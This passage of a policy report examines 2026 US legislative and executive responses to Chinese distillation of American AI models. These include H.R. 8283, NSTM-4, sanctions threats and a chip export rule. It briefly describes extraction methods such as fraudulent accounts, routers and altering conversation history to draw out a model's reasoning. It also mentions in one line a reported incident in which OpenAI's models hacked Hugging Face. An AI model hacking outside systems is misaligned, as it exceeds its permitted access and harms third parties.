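The main bill on distillation is H.R. 8283, which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced on 15 April with Moolenaar as cosponsor. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) aims to stop foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features of closed-source, American-owned artificial intelligence models", according to its long title. The bill went to the Foreign Affairs Committee because the Select Committee cannot act on legislation.

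Huizenga's bill names neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek. Moolenaar had received the memo, so at least one of the bill's two sponsors knew of OpenAI's requests. But some of the bill's wording is closer to Anthropic's February report. The bill targets a "fraudulent account network provider". Anthropic had written of "fraudulent accounts", while OpenAI had called such businesses unauthorized resellers. The bill also allows officials to infer a distiller's purpose from coordinated accounts and from timing that matches the development of another model, which is the kind of evidence Anthropic had used against MiniMax. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic's report influenced the drafting at least as much as the memo did.

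The bill would make it a "model extraction attack" to extract a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model. The extraction must also meet any one of three conditions:

1. The developer gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. The developer uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
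3. The developer breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using outputs to build another model.

OpenAI's allegations would meet the first condition if it could show that the employees who used routers were also collecting training data. The third condition reaches much further, because it requires no deception at all:

| Case | An attack under the bill? | Could the government list the developer? |
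|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reaches ChatGPT through a router and trains a model on its answers | Yes | Yes |
| A French start-up uses an honest account to train a rival chatbot on ChatGPT's answers | Yes, because it breaks OpenAI's terms | Yes, because any foreign distiller counts as an "entity of concern" |
| An American start-up does the same | Yes | No, because only foreign persons count |
| A Chinese company trains on the answers of an American open-weight model | No | No |

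The bill thus covers more than Chinese companies, although its sponsors present it as a measure against foreign adversaries. It also gives labs some control over who can face sanctions, because a lab can change what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms of service. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), an article from the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA, lists this as one of the main objections. It also reports a proposal to limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which would still cover what OpenAI and Anthropic allege but leave out the French start-up.

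The Secretary of State would have 180 days to determine who had carried out such attacks, and would then publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would report to Congress and publish best practices for detecting and preventing distillation. Commerce would also set up a confidential channel for labs to report attacks voluntarily. These last two measures closely match OpenAI's requests for shared intelligence and best practices. However, the text as introduced contains no antitrust exemption for labs that share information.

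The treatment of evidence is a weakness. The government would rely heavily on information from the labs, and it could not publish their confidential information without permission. A company could therefore be put on a public list because of records that a competitor supplied and the company had never seen. Critics reportedly want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each name. The quoted passages of OpenAI's memo show why this is needed, since they would not be enough for such a summary.

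A listed company would not automatically face penalties. The president could block its property in the United States, but DeepSeek has little there. Officials from several agencies would also vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Being added would probably hurt DeepSeek more than frozen assets, because it could cut off chips and the kind of technical help Moolenaar described in January.

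Read literally, however, the Entity List provision covers only attacks that occur after the first assessment is complete. If the State Department took all 180 days, the officials would have to vote 30 days later and could consider at most a month of conduct. The public list is also limited, to attacks in "the past year". If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the assessment would be due in late June 2027. DeepSeek's alleged campaign against Claude in July 2026 would barely qualify, and the activity OpenAI observed before February 2026 would be too old.

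The Entity List provision also covers affiliates, but only those linked by at least 50% ownership. A separate partnership owns almost all of DeepSeek's shares, so High-Flyer might not be covered unless officials treated Liang Wenfeng's stakes in the two firms as a sufficient link.

The bill would cover resellers such as CloseAI if they knowingly gave Chinese companies access that a lab's location rules forbid. Huizenga made an exception for services that only help people in countries like China reach the internet for free expression, which should protect ordinary VPN providers. But the definition of a fraudulent provider applies only to foreign entities, so the bill would do little about routers based in the United States. In the quoted passages, OpenAI did not limit its request for action on routers to foreign ones.

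The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed the bill on 30 June and wrote that it would close a loophole that lets China avoid chip controls by distilling American models "instead of training its own". But distillers still have to train their own models. The bill also punishes distillation after the fact and leaves the labs to prevent it.

The Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracker. The amendments may have fixed some of these problems. The vote shows that Democrats as well as Republicans supported action on distillation, although no Democrat had commented on OpenAI's memo in February. The full House has not passed the bill. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to do so on 15 November. Unless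 both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Hansen argues that the bill would give American labs more time to develop models safely, and she begins with a July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. But a law against foreign distillers would not add any monitoring of OpenAI's own models. It would improve safety only if American labs slowed down once they had a longer lead, which the bill does not require.

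### The White House memorandum and the joint investigation

On 23 April, the day after Toner testified, the White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum in which Michael Kratsios accused foreign actors, principally in China, of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. According to 何, the memorandum treats foreign extraction as a national security threat and existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws as inadequate to deal with it on a large scale. If so, the White House was closer to those who want new legislation than to those who think the labs should try the courts first.

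The passages of NSTM-4 that reporters have quoted don't mention OpenAI's memo. ASIS International links the two only by noting as background that OpenAI and Anthropic had told Congress about distillation from China. It names the House Foreign Affairs Committee as the recipient, but OpenAI sent its memo to the Select Committee. The timing is poor evidence that OpenAI's memo prompted NSTM-4, because the White House had also seen the reports from Google and Anthropic by then, and its own David Sacks had been making the accusation since early 2025.

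Six days later, Moolenaar opened another inquiry with Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax among the developers of interest. The chairmen were concerned about American organizations adopting cheap Chinese models, and they mentioned distillation as background. Their inquiry addresses the commercial worry behind the memo, because a ban on using DeepSeek's models would help OpenAI whether or not DeepSeek had distilled anything.

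Senator Tom Cotton made a related argument in a July letter to Lutnick. He warned that defense contractors were using a coding tool connected with Chinese models and that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for one of its Copilot products. Like the witness at the Select Committee's hearing, he put chips first, opening his recommendations with strict export controls on advanced computing.

### The sanctions threats of summer 2026

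The administration's tone hardened in July, five months after the memo, because of an accusation involving Moonshot and Anthropic rather than DeepSeek and OpenAI. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported a senior official's allegation that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Senior officials then said that Chinese AI companies could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions.

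Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release of Kimi K3 had compressed a year of unresolved debate into one news cycle. His title echoes OpenAI's complaint about free-riding, but he too was responding to the model's release. Kimi K3, a popular new Chinese model, evidently did more to prompt threats of sanctions than OpenAI's warning did.

China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July by accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatening countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). Any sanctions would therefore risk retaliation against American companies, and the companies affected might not be the labs asking for protection.

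The threats had led to little action by the autumn. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation as of October, and that the executive branch had issued no comprehensive new policy on the subject, despite NSTM-4. In mid-November Hansen was still calling for Entity List sanctions. The security agencies' September advisory did not cite OpenAI's memo in its passage on DeepSeek.

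The labs had moved faster than the government. According to Zhou, Anthropic made a change in October called "preserved thinking", which stops users from altering a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also separated its models more strictly from one another. It credits these and other defenses with a steep fall in harvested data, a far larger effect than anyone has claimed for a government measure so far.

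Anthropic's success would also allow a test of OpenAI's argument for ecosystem security, which holds that distillers turn to the least protected provider. If that is true, OpenAI and Google should have seen more distillation attempts since October. If they have not seen an increase, one company's defenses alone may achieve more than OpenAI told Congress.

### The autumn bill and the chip rule

In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed a milder approach than sanctions, the AI Cyber Defense Act. The bill would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It would also create a roundtable of governments and AI companies to develop standards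 for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

The bill resembles OpenAI's request for best practices and FDD's February proposal. But Johnson's article links OpenAI's accusations to its later report on a distillation campaign, not to the memo. Neither sponsor mentioned the memo in the remarks he quotes.

NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that supports open models. This could be the most useful part of the bill, since H.R. 8283, CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum all make that distinction differently. Voluntary standards would also avoid punishing a company on secret evidence, but the careless providers OpenAI was worried about could ignore them.

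Harrigan told Johnson that China might be choosing to stay six to twelve months behind, distilling American models for "5 to 10% of the spend" and saving its money to overtake the United States later. He gave no source for the percentage in the interview. His theory also leaves out a simpler explanation for low Chinese spending on computing: the US government restricts the chips Chinese companies can buy. DeepSeek has also been scaling up, since V4-Pro needed much more computing power than V3.

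The most concrete government action was a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced on 15 November. Chinese companies that could not buy these chips had been able to rent them through data centers in other countries. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a license for advanced chips to be used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also extends license requirements to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some American-owned buyers.

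This rule comes closest to OpenAI's request to limit adversaries' access to American computing and cloud services. But BIS did not mention OpenAI or distillation when it announced the rule, and said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls. Congress and the administration had been arguing about those controls since well before the memo. Moolenaar welcomed the rule the next day, saying it closed loopholes China had exploited for years, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He did not mention OpenAI either.

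The rule appears to be aimed at companies that rent out chips, not at labs whose models answer prompts. A DeepSeek engineer who reaches ChatGPT through a router also uses American computing power, but only a tiny fraction of what a training run uses. If the rule makes it harder for DeepSeek to rent chips abroad, ready-made answers from American models will become more valuable to it, and the labs will have to rely on their own defenses to stop it from collecting them.
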